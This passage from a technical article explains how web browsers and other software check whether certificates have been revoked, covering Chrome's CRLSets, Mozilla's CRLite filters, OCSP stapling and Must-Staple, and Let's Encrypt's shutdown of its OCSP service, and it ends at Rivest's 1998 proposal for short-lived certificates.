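The check was soft-fail, so a failed request should not have stopped apps from opening. Johnson found that apps opened normally if he blocked trustd's connection, and AppleInsider's *Apple system issue causing app install runtime problems* (2020) reported that disconnecting the Mac from the internet also worked. Either way, the request failed at once and macOS continued without a status. With the connection open, the Mac kept waiting for a responder that was too overloaded to reply. A soft-fail client still has to wait for some time before giving up, and if it waits too long, a slow responder does more damage than an offline one.

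News reports often confused this check with notarization, Apple's scan of an app for malicious software. Scripting OS X's *Weekly News Summary for Admins* (2020) quotes Johnson's correction that a Mac looks up notarization only when an app first opens, but can check the developer's certificate at any launch. That explains why apps people had used for years stopped opening.

Some users got their apps working again by adding a line to a system file so that the Mac couldn't find Apple's responder. The same summary includes a reminder to delete the line once Apple had repaired the service. With the line still in place, a Mac would keep opening apps but could not check whether Apple had revoked a developer's certificate.

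## Sending revocations to browsers in advance: CRLSets and CRLite

If a browser asks the issuer about a certificate during the connection, an attacker can block the request. Browser makers can avoid this by downloading the issuers' CRLs, condensing them into one file and sending that file to every browser ahead of time. When the customer opens bank.example, her browser looks up the certificate on her own device. The thief has no request to block, and the issuer doesn't learn which site she is visiting.

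Google announced such a list for Chrome in 2012, after two people from the issuer AffirmTrust proposed the idea to the CA/Browser Forum. Until then, browser makers responded to serious incidents by releasing a new browser version, which took effect only when the user restarted the browser.

### What blocking the updates achieves

An attacker can block these updates too, but ImperialViolet notes that the block must last without a break from the revocation until the attack. Suppose a thief with the bank's stolen certificate runs a fake Wi-Fi access point in a café. The customer's laptop received the revocation at home on 22 July. When she connects in the café on 23 July, the thief can block all further updates, but her laptop already has the entry for the stolen certificate.

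An attacker who is always between the customer and the internet, such as a state or an intruder in her home router, can block updates to her browser's revocation list for months. Her browser then keeps using a list that predates the revocation and accepts the stolen certificate until it expires on 17 December. Browsers could refuse every site once their list is too old, but then a laptop that had been switched off for a month couldn't open the hotel login page it needs to get online and update its list.

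A newly installed browser may have no list. The Firefox installer did not include one, according to *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025), an account by the lead engineer of Firefox's system. In Firefox's test version, 2 percent of revocation checks took place in browsers that had not downloaded a list, in some cases because the user had turned off the download mechanism.

### Chrome's short list

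Google's lists are called CRLSets. *CRLSets*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says they are mainly for blocking certificates quickly in an emergency and secondarily for ordinary revocations. Google downloads each CRL at most once every few hours, verifies its signature and copies some of the entries into the current CRLSet. It publishes the code that reads a CRLSet but not the process that selects the entries.

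Older documents give some of Google's selection rules. In 2012 Google required that its crawler could download a CRL over HTTP and that the CRL followed the technical standard and contained no negative serial numbers. It preferred CRLs for extended validation certificates and CRLs with reason codes. An earlier version of the Chromium page describes a filter that admitted only entries with no reason code, the code "unspecified" or a code for a compromise. The whole CRLSet could not exceed 250 KB. If one CRL suddenly grew and pushed it over that limit, Google typically dropped that CRL and told the issuer. A mass revocation could therefore remove an issuer's entries from Chrome when they were most numerous.

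CRLSets have worked well in emergencies. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley answered GRC's criticism that Chrome missed most revocations. He wrote that he had never promised completeness, and that the list let Google react quickly to incidents such as the break-in at the issuer DigiNotar. A more recent case supports this. According to Help Net Security's *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* (2026), a researcher found on 17 October 2026 that eight intermediate certificates of the issuer eMudhra had weak private keys, one of which was the number 4. Anyone who worked out such a key could have issued a certificate for any website. Chrome and Firefox blocked all eight the same day.

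Firefox has its own short list of revoked intermediate certificates, OneCRL. The list can be short because there are few intermediates and issuers rarely revoke them. Mozilla's original plan for a pushed list, *Security/Features/Browser CRL*, also covered the certificates of individual websites, which are far more numerous.

In 2014, Langley estimated how large a complete list of revocations would be. A quick search of public certificate logs found 4.2 million, which would have taken 39 MB in a CRLSet. He thought a system should allow for about 35 million within five years, or 300 MB, partly because effective revocation would attract more use. For example, he believed Symantec had experimented with selling long-lived certificates one year at a time and revoking those whose owners did not renew. He doubted that revocation should take up so much of users' bandwidth and memory, which other security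 features also needed. Revocations grew much more slowly than he allowed for, and Schanck counted 8.7 million in October 2024.

Chrome began covering ordinary revocations more systematically in the second quarter of 2024, when Google started adding certificates revoked with the keyCompromise code. A Chrome developer said that browsers should block these within 24 to 48 hours. The CRLSet of 16 October 2024 contained 28,669 certificates in 540 kB. Schanck's survey found 28,575 certificates with that code on the same day, so Chrome was probably including nearly all of them. They made up about 0.3 percent of all revocations. In 2025, Mozilla said that a typical CRLSet was 600 kB and included about 35,000 of four million revocations.

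Google intends to keep focusing on stolen keys. Its *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new kind of certificate that can resist quantum computers, and suggests replacing CRLs with a system that covers only key compromise. Mozilla opposes limiting coverage this way. It says that about half of all revocations have no reason code, and that some of those certificate holders probably had a security problem they did not want to advertise.

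Mozilla has the better argument for today's certificates. If a stranger obtained a certificate for bank.example through a faulty domain check, its revocation would be coded "superseded", so a list of compromised keys would leave it out. Google also wants to make the evidence of domain control public so that outsiders can find faulty checks, but finding a wrongly issued certificate does not withdraw it.

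### Building a complete list

CRLite includes every revocation that Mozilla can collect. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and Mozilla developed it for Firefox. It relies on the public certificate logs, known as Certificate Transparency logs, which browsers require issuers to use. From these logs, Mozilla can learn nearly every certificate that a browser will meet before the browser meets it. Its servers then proceed as follows:

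1. They read the logs and store three facts about each unexpired certificate: a digest of the issuer's public key, the serial number and the hour of expiry.
2. They download the CRLs that issuers must disclose in a shared database, and mark the certificates that appear on them.
3. They build a compact screening filter that recognizes every revoked certificate but also raises some false alarms.
4. They run every known certificate through the screening filter to find the false alarms.
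5. They build a correction filter that separates the false alarms from the revoked certificates.

Schanck reports that building the filters and checking the result against every known certificate takes about five minutes on one powerful workstation.

Step 2 depends on issuers publishing CRLs. Mozilla's *The End-to-End Design of CRLite* (2020) describes an early version that covered about 100 million certificates, while about 300 million others gave no CRL address. Let's Encrypt did not publish CRLs at the time. Mozilla's rules now require issuers to disclose their CRLs.

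The screening filter is a table of ones and zeros. A fixed formula uses a certificate's issuer and serial number to select some of the table's rows. Mozilla fills the table so that, for every revoked certificate, the selected rows add up to an even number in each column. Mozilla's servers find such a table by solving a very large set of linear equations, which works if the table has about 2 percent more rows than there are revoked certificates. For an unrevoked certificate, each column has a 50 percent chance of adding up to an even number. With six columns, about one unrevoked certificate in 64 gets even sums in all of them and causes a false alarm.

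On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's servers had records of 903 million unexpired certificates, 8.7 million of them revoked. With six columns and a single table for all issuers, the screening filter would have wrongly flagged about 14 million good certificates as revoked, and a browser that relied on it alone would have refused them.

The correction filter needs only one column. Its rows add up to an even number for the 8.7 million revoked certificates and to an odd number for the 14 million false alarms. It doesn't have to cover the other 880 million certificates, because the screening filter has already shown that they aren't revoked. The browser refuses a certificate only if both filters give an even result. This method depends on the logs, because Mozilla can't correct a false alarm for a certificate it has never seen.

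### The smallest possible file

There is a limit to how far such a list can shrink. Suppose issuers have revoked R of N certificates, where R is much smaller than N. There are about N^R ways to pick R certificates one after another. The order doesn't matter, so you divide by the number of orders, R!, which is roughly (R/e)^R for large R, where e is about 2.718. That leaves about (eN/R)^R possible sets of revoked certificates.

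Each of these sets needs a different file, or the browser could not tell them apart. A file of b bits can have 2^b different contents, so 2^b must be at least (eN/R)^R. Taking logarithms gives the minimum size:

b ≈ R × log2(eN/R) bits

With 4 million revoked certificates among an illustrative 1 billion, eN/R is about 680 and its base-2 logarithm is 9.4. Each revoked certificate therefore takes at least 9.4 bits, and the whole file is at least 37.6 million bits, or 4.7 MB. An entry in an ordinary CRL takes about 300 bits. Most of the saving comes from leaving out the serial numbers, which the browser already has from the certificate it is checking.

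With the actual figures for 31 October 2024, the formula gives a minimum of 8.85 MB. Two filters built for all issuers together would have taken about 9.5 MB, only 8 percent more. But the file Mozilla published that day was 7.0 MB, and its typical file in 2025 was 4 MB, less than the 4.7 MB in the illustration.

### Dividing the certificates by issuer

Mozilla's files can be smaller than this minimum because the formula treats every set of R certificates as equally likely to be the revoked ones, while some issuers revoke a far larger share of their certificates than others. Schanck's data structure, the Clubcard, divides the certificates into blocks by issuer and fits the filters to each block's revocation rate.

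If, in the same illustration, two issuers had signed 500 million certificates each and all 4 million revocations came from one of them, a short note could record that the other had revoked nothing. The 4 million revocations would then have to be located among 500 million certificates, which takes 8.4 bits each and shrinks the file from 4.7 to 4.2 MB.

Real issuers differ less neatly, but the saving is larger because there are many more of them. The sizes for 31 October 2024 were:

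| File or theoretical minimum | Size |
|---|---|
| CRLite's original design, a long series of filters | 15.1 MB |
| Minimum for undivided certificates | 8.8 MB |
| Clubcard, divided by issuer | 7.0 MB |
| Minimum when divided by issuer | 6.3 MB |
| Minimum when divided by issuer and hour of expiry | 5.2 MB |

Dividing by expiry as well would save space because revocation rates also change over time. But the file has to describe every block, and describing so many small blocks would use up some of the space saved. Mozilla had not adopted this division when the paper appeared.

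Mass revocations are the hardest case for the design. Schanck considers an issuer with 180 million certificates that has revoked one in a thousand, which adds about 0.29 MB to the file. If the issuer suddenly revoked half of them, its share would grow to 25.4 MB, because a half-revoked block is the least predictable. Revoking all 14 million certificates from one faulty week would add up to 10.6 MB if the file is divided only by issuer. Dividing it by expiry too would cut that to 0.27 MB, because whole blocks would be revoked and each would need only one mark. Mozilla said in 2025 that it was working on new ways to divide the file for such events.

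### Updates and the first day of a certificate

The browser receives new revocations in small additional Clubcards, each covering only the certificates revoked since the last one. It searches all the Clubcards it has and rejects a certificate if any of them lists it. Each search takes about 10 microseconds, so searching three months of daily updates takes less than a millisecond.

Firefox downloads a full file every 45 days and an update every 12 hours, an average of 300 kB a day according to Mozilla. The 4 MB full file accounts for about 90 kB of that daily average, and the updates account for the rest. More frequent updates would shorten the exposure window but use more bandwidth. Schanck estimated 493 kB a day for updates every six hours with a full file every 20 days, and 150 kB a day for updates every two days with a full file every 180 days. Downloading all the CRLs every day would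 take about 300 MB a day.

CRLite cannot determine whether a certificate newer than its data has been revoked. Log operators commit to publishing new entries within a set time, typically 24 hours, so a filter may miss certificates from the last day. The browser therefore checks the log's signed timestamp, which comes with the certificate, and uses the filter only if the timestamp falls within the period the filter covers. Otherwise, a new, valid certificate could appear revoked by chance.

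In the test version of Firefox, CRLite handled 93 percent of revocation checks. Another 5 percent were for certificates that the filters didn't cover. Schanck thought these were probably new certificates and certificates from private issuers, such as a company's internal one. At that time, Firefox could still ask the issuer about them through OCSP. Mozilla planned to end those requests for the most basic certificates in Firefox 142. If it did, a new certificate of that kind goes unchecked for about a day unless the web server sends its status.

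Larisch and colleagues list among CRLite's advantages that a browser need not accept a certificate when a revocation check fails. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* likewise sets a goal of hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible". The exception is a certificate's first day, before the filters cover it. This gap matters most for wrongly issued certificates, which an attacker can use at once, since a stolen key usually belongs to an older certificate that the filters cover.

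### The rollout in Firefox

CRLite took eight years to reach ordinary users. The 2017 proposal estimated a first download of 10 MB and daily updates of 580 kB. Mozilla tried it in test versions of Firefox, but the number of certificates kept growing. By mid-2024 the full file averaged 18 MB and the updates 800 kB a day, so a user would have downloaded about 26 MB every ten days. Mike Hamburg, a cryptographer, presented the two-filter design in 2022, and Schanck added the division into blocks.

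Ristić (2025) reports in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* that Mozilla tested the new design in Firefox 135 and 136 and scheduled it for all desktop users with Firefox 137, due on 1 April 2025. Mozilla's engineers also give 137 as the first version with CRLite for everyone on Windows, Mac and Linux, but Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* dates production use from Firefox 142. Android followed in Firefox 145, according to Mozilla's *Enable CRLite on mobile*.

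In an experiment with Firefox 130, CRLite also cut the average time to set up an encrypted connection by 17 percent, from 172.4 to 143.4 milliseconds. Most of the gain came from avoiding OCSP requests, which fell from 17 to 2 percent of revocation checks. The drop in Mozilla's median connection time during the later rollout is weaker evidence, because other changes to Firefox or websites could have contributed to it.

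### What software checks at the end of 2026

The table shows which software uses these lists and what happens when the issuer revokes a website's certificate for a reason other than a compromised key.

| Software | How it checks by default | Certificate revoked for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | CRLSets, no online checks | usually accepts |
| Edge | CRLSets, at least in version 88 | probably accepts |
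| Firefox on desktop and Android | CRLite, with OneCRL for intermediates | refuses, except in roughly the first day |
| Safari and Mac or iPhone apps that use Apple's networking functions | Apple's list, with OCSP for some issuers | refused in a 2026 test of Safari, but user reports differ |
| curl on Ubuntu 26.10 | CRLite data | refuses once it has downloaded the data |
| curl on Windows | Windows' own check | refuses |
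| Most other Linux software that uses OpenSSL | none | accepts |

For Safari, Apple's *TLS security* says that Apple devices regularly receive a list compiled from the CRLs of the issuers Apple trusts. If an issuer has revoked too many certificates to list one by one, the device may require an OCSP response and refuse the connection if none arrives (hard-fail).

Users have reported different results with Safari. In *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user found in 2025 that Safari accepted a revoked test certificate from Let's Encrypt, which had stopped offering OCSP, while Chrome and Firefox usually blocked it. An Apple engineer called the issue complex and declined to explain it. In another thread, *Certificate revocation check with SecPolicyCreateRevocation/SecTrustEvaluateWithError does not work*, a user reported that Safari did detect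 the revocation on the same test site.

In April 2026, APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, tested three browsers with a revoked certificate (*Revocation of X.509 certificates*, 2026). Chrome connected, while Safari and Firefox refused. APNIC took this as proof that Safari and Firefox send OCSP requests. However, a list of revoked certificates stored on the device would have produced the same refusals, and in Firefox CRLite is the more likely cause.

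The evidence for the Edge entry is weaker. *How Do Browsers Handle Revoked SSL/TLS Certificates?*, a test by the issuer SSL.com, shows that Edge 88 had the same CRLSet version as Chrome. Edge 88 is several years old, but Microsoft still builds Edge from Chromium's code.

Other software has lagged behind browsers, especially on Linux. Windows and macOS provide revocation checks as a system service, while Linux programs outside browsers do not check at all, according to the summary of *Upki*, a talk by Ochtman, one of the developers working on the problem. *Is there a CRL push infrastructure for Linux*, a discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, shows the download tool curl rejecting a revoked certificate on Windows without any special settings. On Ubuntu 26.04, a version of Linux, curl connected to a site with a revoked certificate.

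Ochtman's project, upki, gives Linux programs Mozilla's CRLite data. In Ubuntu 26.10, curl uses this data, which the computer refreshes every six hours. Until the first download finishes, curl accepts revoked certificates as before. Ubuntu's developers plan to add the check to OpenSSL in Ubuntu 27.04, which would cover most of the more than 1,000 packages that use OpenSSL directly. *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu (2026)* warns that programs that bypass OpenSSL's normal verification will need their own changes.

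Browser makers have largely accepted Langley's argument against online checks and moved to lists stored on the device. His other objection, that a complete list takes too much data to send, no longer holds for Firefox on computers and Android phones, where revocation now works for most certificates within about a day of the issuer's decision. Chrome protects its users quickly in emergencies and when someone has reported a key stolen, but gives them little protection against other wrongly held certificates. Revocation still did not work for most Linux programs outside the browser at the end of 2026. For example, a shop's payment server that connects to bank.example through an unmodified OpenSSL would accept the stolen certificate until 17 December.

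## OCSP stapling, Must-Staple and the end of OCSP at Let's Encrypt

CRLSets and CRLite let the browser avoid contacting the issuer during a connection. An older method, OCSP stapling, does this by having the web server obtain the signed status of its own certificate from the issuer and pass it to every visitor. Stapling became a standard in 2006, and a stricter form called Must-Staple followed in 2015, but neither spread far enough to make OCSP work. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in 2025 and now publishes revocations only in CRLs.

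### How stapling works

At bank.example, stapling takes six steps:

1. The bank's server sends the issuer's responder an ordinary OCSP request about its own certificate.
2. The responder returns a signed status, and the server stores it.
3. A customer's browser asks for a stapled status in its opening message.
4. The server sends the stored response together with the certificate.
5. The browser checks the issuer's signature and the dates, as it would if it had fetched the response itself.
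6. The server fetches a new response before the old one expires.

Nobody has to trust the bank for this, because it can't alter a response that the issuer has signed. The issuer no longer learns who visits the site, and the customer no longer waits for a second server. The issuer also answers fewer requests, since a server needs only a couple of responses a week however many visitors it has. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, stapled mainly for Firefox users. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Research and respond to Let's Encrypt's intent to deprecate OCSP*, Firefox would otherwise have asked the issuer about each certificate with an OCSP address.

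A staple normally covers only the site's own certificate, so the browser has to check the intermediates some other way. Adoption was also patchy. In April 2018, about 35 percent of the popular sites whose certificates supported OCSP stapled a response, according to Chung and colleagues. A single company could noticeably change the total, as when the number of stapling sites with Cloudflare certificates rose from 11,675 to 78,907 between 18 May and 15 June 2017.

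### Old responses and missing ones

In *The Slow Death of OCSP*, Ristić (2025) surveyed several popular issuers and found that their OCSP responses were valid for about seven days. The Baseline Requirements allowed validity periods from eight hours to ten days. Microsoft's *Program Requirements*, which apply to issuers that Windows trusts, set a maximum of seven days and called for a new response halfway through the validity period.

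A thief who has the certificate's private key can also staple a response saved just before the revocation. If responses last seven days and a new one comes out every three and a half days, the newest always has between three and a half and seven days left, so the thief can present it for that long. With ten-day responses, the thief would have six to ten days, because the rules required new information within four days. A nonce can't prevent this, because the server stores one response for all its visitors and can't include a fresh number from each browser.

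But the thief doesn't need an old response, because a fake site can leave out the staple and the browser can't tell it from the many legitimate sites that don't staple. If the browser then asks the issuer, the thief can block the request, and a soft-failing browser accepts the certificate. Stapling removed most of OCSP's drawbacks without making it safer. Scott Helme, a security researcher who had recommended stapling for over a decade, wrote that it "only removes the negatives".

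### Requiring the staple

Must-Staple is a certificate extension meant to close this gap. A site's operator asks for it when requesting a certificate, and the issuer adds it before signing. A browser that supports Must-Staple then refuses the connection unless it receives a valid staple. The thief can't remove the extension, because any change to the certificate would invalidate the issuer's signature.

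This is a form of hard-fail with milder side effects than the one browser makers had rejected. The server fetches each response days ahead, so a short outage at the issuer does no harm as long as the server keeps its stored copy. A hotel's login page can staple its own status, so the guest's browser doesn't have to reach the issuer. Only sites that have asked for the extension are at risk.

If the bank's certificate had the extension and every browser enforced it, the thief could staple the "good" response of 20 July only until it expired on 27 July. After that, no browser would accept the stolen certificate. The customer whose browser never received news of the revocation would have an exposure window of 17 days instead of 160. Must-Staple does this by adding a second, much earlier expiry date, which the issuer has to keep extending.

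The 2017 AppSecCali talk *OCSP Stapling in the Wild* called Must-Staple the dream of certificate revocation for this reason, but listed obstacles that included unreliable responders, faulty server software and devices with wrong clocks. Must-Staple also doesn't stop an attacker who tricks an issuer into signing a new certificate for the bank's name, because the attacker can leave the extension out of the request.

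### Was the web ready in 2018?

A site that uses Must-Staple depends on its issuer's responder, its visitors' browsers and its own server software. Chung and colleagues tested all three in 2018, in the study that provided the earlier figures on responder outages.

The researchers first measured how widely the extension was used. Of 112.8 million valid certificates on 24 April 2018, 95.4 percent contained an OCSP address, but only 29,709, fewer than 3 in 10,000, required a staple. Let's Encrypt had issued 97.3 percent of those 29,709. Among the million most popular sites, 100 used the extension.

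The responders had faults besides their outages. Eight persistently returned malformed responses, some consisting only of the character "0". Fifteen returned responses that were not valid yet, which any browser with an accurate clock would reject. The researchers also requested the OCSP status of about 728,000 unexpired certificates that the issuers' CRLs listed as revoked. Five responders returned "good" for a total of 11 of them. Two of the issuers responsible explained that they kept separate databases for CRLs and OCSP. Must-Staple would have given no protection for those 11 certificates, because a thief could have kept fetching fresh "good" responses to staple.

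Such disagreements were very rare, though, and the researchers did not consider responders an obstacle to Must-Staple. Outages typically lasted a few hours and the median response was valid for a week, so a well-built server could keep stapling a cached response until the responder recovered.

The researchers tested browsers by getting a Must-Staple certificate from Let's Encrypt for a domain they had bought and setting up a server with stapling switched off. A browser that supported Must-Staple should have refused to connect. All 16 combinations of browser and operating system they tried asked for a staple, but only Firefox on Windows, Mac, Linux and Android refused to connect when none came. The other 12, which included Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox on the iPhone, connected without asking the issuer for the certificate's status.

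For the server tests, the researchers ran their own responder, so that they could make it fail on demand. They tested Apache and Nginx, two of the most popular web servers:

| Situation | Apache 2.4.18 | Nginx 1.13.12 |
|---|---|---|
| First visitor arrives and the server has no stored response | makes the visitor wait while it fetches one | sends no staple |
| Stored response has expired | keeps sending it | fetches a new one |
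| Responder is down or returns an error | discards a response that is still valid | keeps sending the stored response until it expires |

With Must-Staple, each of these faults except Apache's delay could make Firefox refuse an honest site. Apache's reaction to errors did the most damage, because it threw away the stored copy when the site needed it, so a brief outage at the issuer could take the site offline. Operators also had to turn on stapling themselves in both programs.

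These were software bugs that other developers had avoided. Ristić says Microsoft's web server IIS and the open-source server Caddy staple reliably. Chung and colleagues thought a few large issuers, browser makers and server developers could make Must-Staple widely usable with modest effort.

### Why Must-Staple did not spread

Chrome's developers declined to support Must-Staple. In *Feature request*, a discussion on a Chromium mailing list, a user argued that a site operator who asks for Must-Staple has accepted the risk, so the browser should honor the request. The developers replied that it was not on Chromium's roadmap because experience and user data showed that it was "not quite ready for prime time", though they did not call the idea fundamentally flawed.

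The user had a point, since the extension affects only sites that choose it. But an operator might not have known how Apache behaved when a responder failed, and the site's visitors would have seen an error in Chrome. Server developers had little reason to hurry while only Firefox enforced the extension, and operators had little reason to risk an outage for protection that most of their visitors would not get.

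By February 2023, only 0.0622 percent of unexpired website certificates had the Must-Staple extension, and about 8 percent of connections in a test version of Firefox came with a staple. Dickson and Clements, two members of Google's Chrome team, gave these figures in *SC-63*, where they argued for changing the rules on OCSP. They considered building on Must-Staple but decided against it. They argued that a browser can't rely on stapling unless every site does it, and that even then every site would depend on highly reliable responders, which issuers had struggled to provide.

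### Making OCSP optional

Until 2024 the CA/Browser Forum required issuers to run an OCSP service for website certificates, while CRLs for those certificates were optional. Let's Encrypt had no CRLs for them until 2022. The forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made OCSP optional and CRLs mandatory from 15 March 2024. Issuers can publish a CRL as one complete list or in parts that together make a complete list. Those that keep OCSP must still meet the same standards for it. The ballot also let issuers omit revocation for certificates that last only a few days.

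Dickson and Clements argued that issuers should be allowed to drop OCSP because it exposes people's browsing history, regularly causes incidents, and costs a great deal to run reliably for the whole web. They wanted CRLs in its place so that software could check revocations privately, for example through CRLSets and CRLite.

Thayer (2023), in *Discussion Period Begins*, raised two objections to the proposal. First, judging by the traffic, many programs still used OCSP and would lose it. Second, the ballot didn't stop an issuer from splitting its CRLs so finely that a request for one part would reveal which site somebody was visiting. The second problem affects programs that download CRLs themselves, but not browsers that get the whole list from their maker.

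Dickson and Clements reported that no software developers had raised concerns about CRL support since they first presented the idea in October 2022. That is weak reassurance, because many developers don't follow the Forum. Kuster (2024), in *Certificate policy*, quotes a message to a security mailing list that was still alerting open-source projects to the change on 11 March 2024, four days before it took effect.

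Let's Encrypt influenced how often an issuer without OCSP must publish CRLs. The draft would have allowed seven days between them. Gable (2023), writing for Let's Encrypt in *Discussion Period Begins*, pointed out that this would be a step backwards, because OCSP rules already guaranteed new information within four days. The final rule gives such issuers four days. The ballot passed in July 2023 with 28 issuers in favor and one, Certinomis, against. Google, Mozilla and Apple also voted yes.

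### Waiting for Microsoft

A Microsoft representative had endorsed the ballot, but Microsoft did not vote on it. Microsoft's rules still required an OCSP address in every website certificate, and it excludes issuers that break those rules from the list that Windows trusts. An issuer that dropped OCSP early would have risked breaking connections from Windows to its customers' websites.

Microsoft (2023) told the Forum in June, a month before the vote, that it would keep the requirement for at least another year because of constraints in its platform. In February 2024, Microsoft said the requirement would stay until at least June (Bakliwal, 2024, *Microsoft CA/B Forum F2F 61*). That autumn, it announced that it would let issuers use OCSP, CRLs or both, with the change expected to start on 1 November (Sokol, 2024, *Microsoft Face to Face Presentation*).

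Microsoft attached the condition that if a certificate has no OCSP address, the CRL that covers it should be smaller than 10 MB, so that Windows users are still protected during a mass revocation. At the average of 38 bytes per entry that Liu and colleagues measured in 2015, a 10 MB list holds about 260,000 revocations. An issuer that had to revoke 3 million certificates, as Let's Encrypt planned to in 2020, would need at least 12 lists.

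### How Let's Encrypt left

Let's Encrypt had answered OCSP requests since its launch nearly ten years earlier. It left in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | announces that it intends to end OCSP |
| 5 December 2024 | publishes the timetable |
| 30 January 2025 | refuses requests for Must-Staple certificates, except from recent users of the extension |
| 7 May 2025 | stops putting OCSP addresses in certificates and refuses all Must-Staple requests |
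| 6 August 2025 | turns off its responders |

Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service* gave no dates because Microsoft was the last company that still required OCSP. Let's Encrypt hoped that Microsoft would change its rules within six to twelve months, and Microsoft did so in about three. The gap between the last two steps follows from the certificates' 90-day lifetime. By 6 August, every certificate with an OCSP address had expired, so no client had a reason to contact the responders.

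Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* gives privacy as the first reason for the decision, since OCSP requests show the certificate issuer which sites people visit. Let's Encrypt did not keep this information on purpose, but a court or government could have compelled it to. When the service closed, Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, added that it might also have kept some by accident. The other reason was that Let's Encrypt wanted to run as few systems as possible, so that it could keep them reliable and compliant, and OCSP had taken up considerable resources every year.

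The traffic shows why. At its peak in 2025, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas gives the rate as more than 140,000 a second, slightly above what the monthly total implies. Akamai, which had donated its content delivery network for ten years, handled most of the requests, but about 15,000 a second still reached the servers of Let's Encrypt, which depends on donations.

Let's Encrypt replaced OCSP with CRLs. It added CRL addresses to its certificates before it removed the OCSP addresses, and Aas states that revocation information now comes exclusively from CRLs. Certificates without an OCSP address lasted just as long as those with one. Wikimedia received a certificate without one on 8 May 2025, the day after the addresses disappeared, and it was valid for the usual 90 days, until 6 August. Let's Encrypt decided on shorter lifetimes separately, but people often describe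 the change as a switch from OCSP to short-lived certificates, probably because Let's Encrypt was preparing a six-day certificate at the same time.

The decision also ended Must-Staple in practice, since nearly all the certificates with the extension had come from Let's Encrypt. The organization's explanation matched what Chung and colleagues had found six years earlier. Most browsers had never supported the extension, and popular web servers still stapled in ways that risked serious downtime. Operators who had used Must-Staple lost little, because Firefox was the only browser in the 2018 test that enforced it, and CRLite was reaching ordinary Firefox users in the same months. CRLite left users exposed for about a day after a revocation, instead of up to a week.

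### What broke

Let's Encrypt told website operators and visitors that they would not notice the change, but warned that other software, such as VPNs, might have trouble. It expected most programs to keep working because most soft-fail. But a program that accepts a certificate when the OCSP responder doesn't answer may still fail when the certificate has no OCSP address. As Helme noted, certificates had fairly reliably contained an OCSP address for over a decade, so some programs had come to expect one.

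Wikimedia ran into this on 15 May 2025. Its engineers had a task open for the planned change, but the system that fetched and stored OCSP responses did not handle the new certificates. At 10:56 they raised the task to their highest priority, "Unbreak Now!". They then switched off stapling and the alarms for outdated responses, and lowered the priority 36 minutes later. Nginx handled the new certificates better, ignoring the instruction to staple and logging a warning. In *Nginx "ssl_stapling" ignored With LetsEncrypt Certbot (2025)*, kbeezie (2025) explained this to operators who were searching for a fix, and the only remedy was to turn stapling off.

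The most disruptive case was a paperwork error by HARICA, a Greek issuer that supplies many universities. In March 2026 it stopped including OCSP addresses in its website certificates, but its published policy still required them, according to HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates without AIA OCSP URI against CP/CPS* (2026). Google's Chrome team reported the inconsistency on 17 July. HARICA then announced that on 25 July it would revoke the affected certificates, which it had issued over nearly four months.

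They included certificates that universities had installed only days before, to replace others that HARICA was revoking for a different error. HM's *Revocation of certificates by HARICA* (2026), a notice from a university in Munich, reports that by 23 July the university's staff had connected their certificate portal to Let's Encrypt instead. Let's Encrypt's certificates have no OCSP address either, but Let's Encrypt hadn't promised one in its policy. The missing address put no visitor at risk, so this was another mass revocation for a formal defect in which only the revocation caused harm.

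### Issuers that still run OCSP

Other issuers have dropped OCSP more slowly. Google Trust Services, which issues certificates for Google and its customers, planned to remove it from most of its certificates in the second half of 2025. Google Trust Services' *April 2025* (2025) gives a reason that Let's Encrypt did not mention, which is that signing OCSP responses uses up capacity that an issuer needs for new certificates in a mass revocation. An issuer with 100 million certificates that prepares a new response for each one every three and a half days has to make about 330 signatures a second, even if nobody requests the responses, while a CRL needs one signature for the whole list.

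Google was still running its OCSP responders in spring 2026. Google Trust Services' *Incident affecting OCSP* (2026) records an 82-minute disruption on 15 April. GlobalSign's *OCSP Request Errors* (2026) reports failed requests to that commercial issuer's service in the same month. Microsoft's issuing service also still ran OCSP in November 2025, when new responders began adding fractions of a second to the dates in their responses. According to Microsoft PKI Services' *OCSP Non-Compliance*, this made connections fail for some clients. A malformed response can therefore take a site offline even for clients that tolerate a missing one. Microsoft went back to its old responders, which had known gaps in their security controls.

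Google, GlobalSign and Microsoft were probably still running OCSP in late 2026, though the evidence dates from April for Google and GlobalSign and from November 2025 for Microsoft. HARICA (2026) told universities in January that it has also kept OCSP for special cases. A working responder doesn't show that an issuer still includes OCSP addresses in new certificates, because the rules require the issuer to keep the responder running as long as any valid certificate contains its address. Certificates issued just before 15 March 2026 could last 398 days, so an issuer that dropped OCSP that month may have to keep its responders running until April 2027.

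## Choosing a certificate lifetime

A revocation reaches Firefox within about a day, and most Linux programs never receive it. But almost every client checks a certificate's expiry date, so an issuer can also protect a site's visitors by giving certificates shorter lifetimes, an idea older than OCSP.

### The 1998 debate

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Ronald Rivest proposed replacing these lists with newer certificates. He argued that whoever accepts a bad certificate bears the risk, so they should decide how recent the evidence has to be. For example, a badge reader at the door of a sensitive room may need proof, at most a day old, that the visitor still works for the company, which a list published once a week can't provide.

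Rivest considered a recently issued certificate the simplest form of recent evidence. The holder would fetch it from the issuer and present it. An employee who lost her job yesterday could not get one, and the badge reader would only have to compare dates.

He also thought ordinary certificates promised too little. They are good until the end date unless revoked, so a careful person always has to check for revocation. He suggested putting three dates in a certificate. The issuer would guarantee it from the first date to the second and expect it to stay good until the third, after which nobody should accept it. Someone reading a bank's opening hours might accept a certificate in the "probable" phase between the second and third dates, while someone making a large payment could insist on one that the issuer still guaranteed.

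Rivest wanted to handle stolen keys separately. The owner would use the stolen key to sign a note declaring it invalid, and agencies would watch for these notes. An agency could then certify that it had received no report against a key, and the holder would present that statement with the certificate. His short-lived certificates were therefore mainly for facts that change, such as employment, whereas key theft is now a major argument for them.

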